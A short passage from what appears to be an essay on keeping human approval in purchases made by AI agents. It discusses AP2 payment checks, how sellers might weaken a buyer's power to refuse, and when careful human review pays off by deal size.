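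Banks and payment companies have their own reasons to keep users involved. Any party to an AP2 payment can demand an extra check that brings an absent user back. PayPal warns that without a common standard, payments by agents would increase fraud and make it unclear who is accountable.

But a seller who wants a buyer's signature may not want the buyer to use the right to refuse as leverage for a lower price. A confirmation button that expires after two minutes would give the seller evidence of approval and leave the buyer almost no time to look elsewhere. Approval could survive in that form and still lose most of its value as leverage, much as fast track kept Congress's vote but took away its power to delay.

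Careful human review is more practical for large deals. On a $12 purchase, the median in Project Deal, a 10 percent better price saves $1.20, which is hardly worth five minutes of review. On a $5 million supply contract, a 1 percent better price saves $50,000, and giving the board a week to read the contract adds little to talks that have lasted months. The seller can usually wait that long, unless another buyer is ready to sign the same day.
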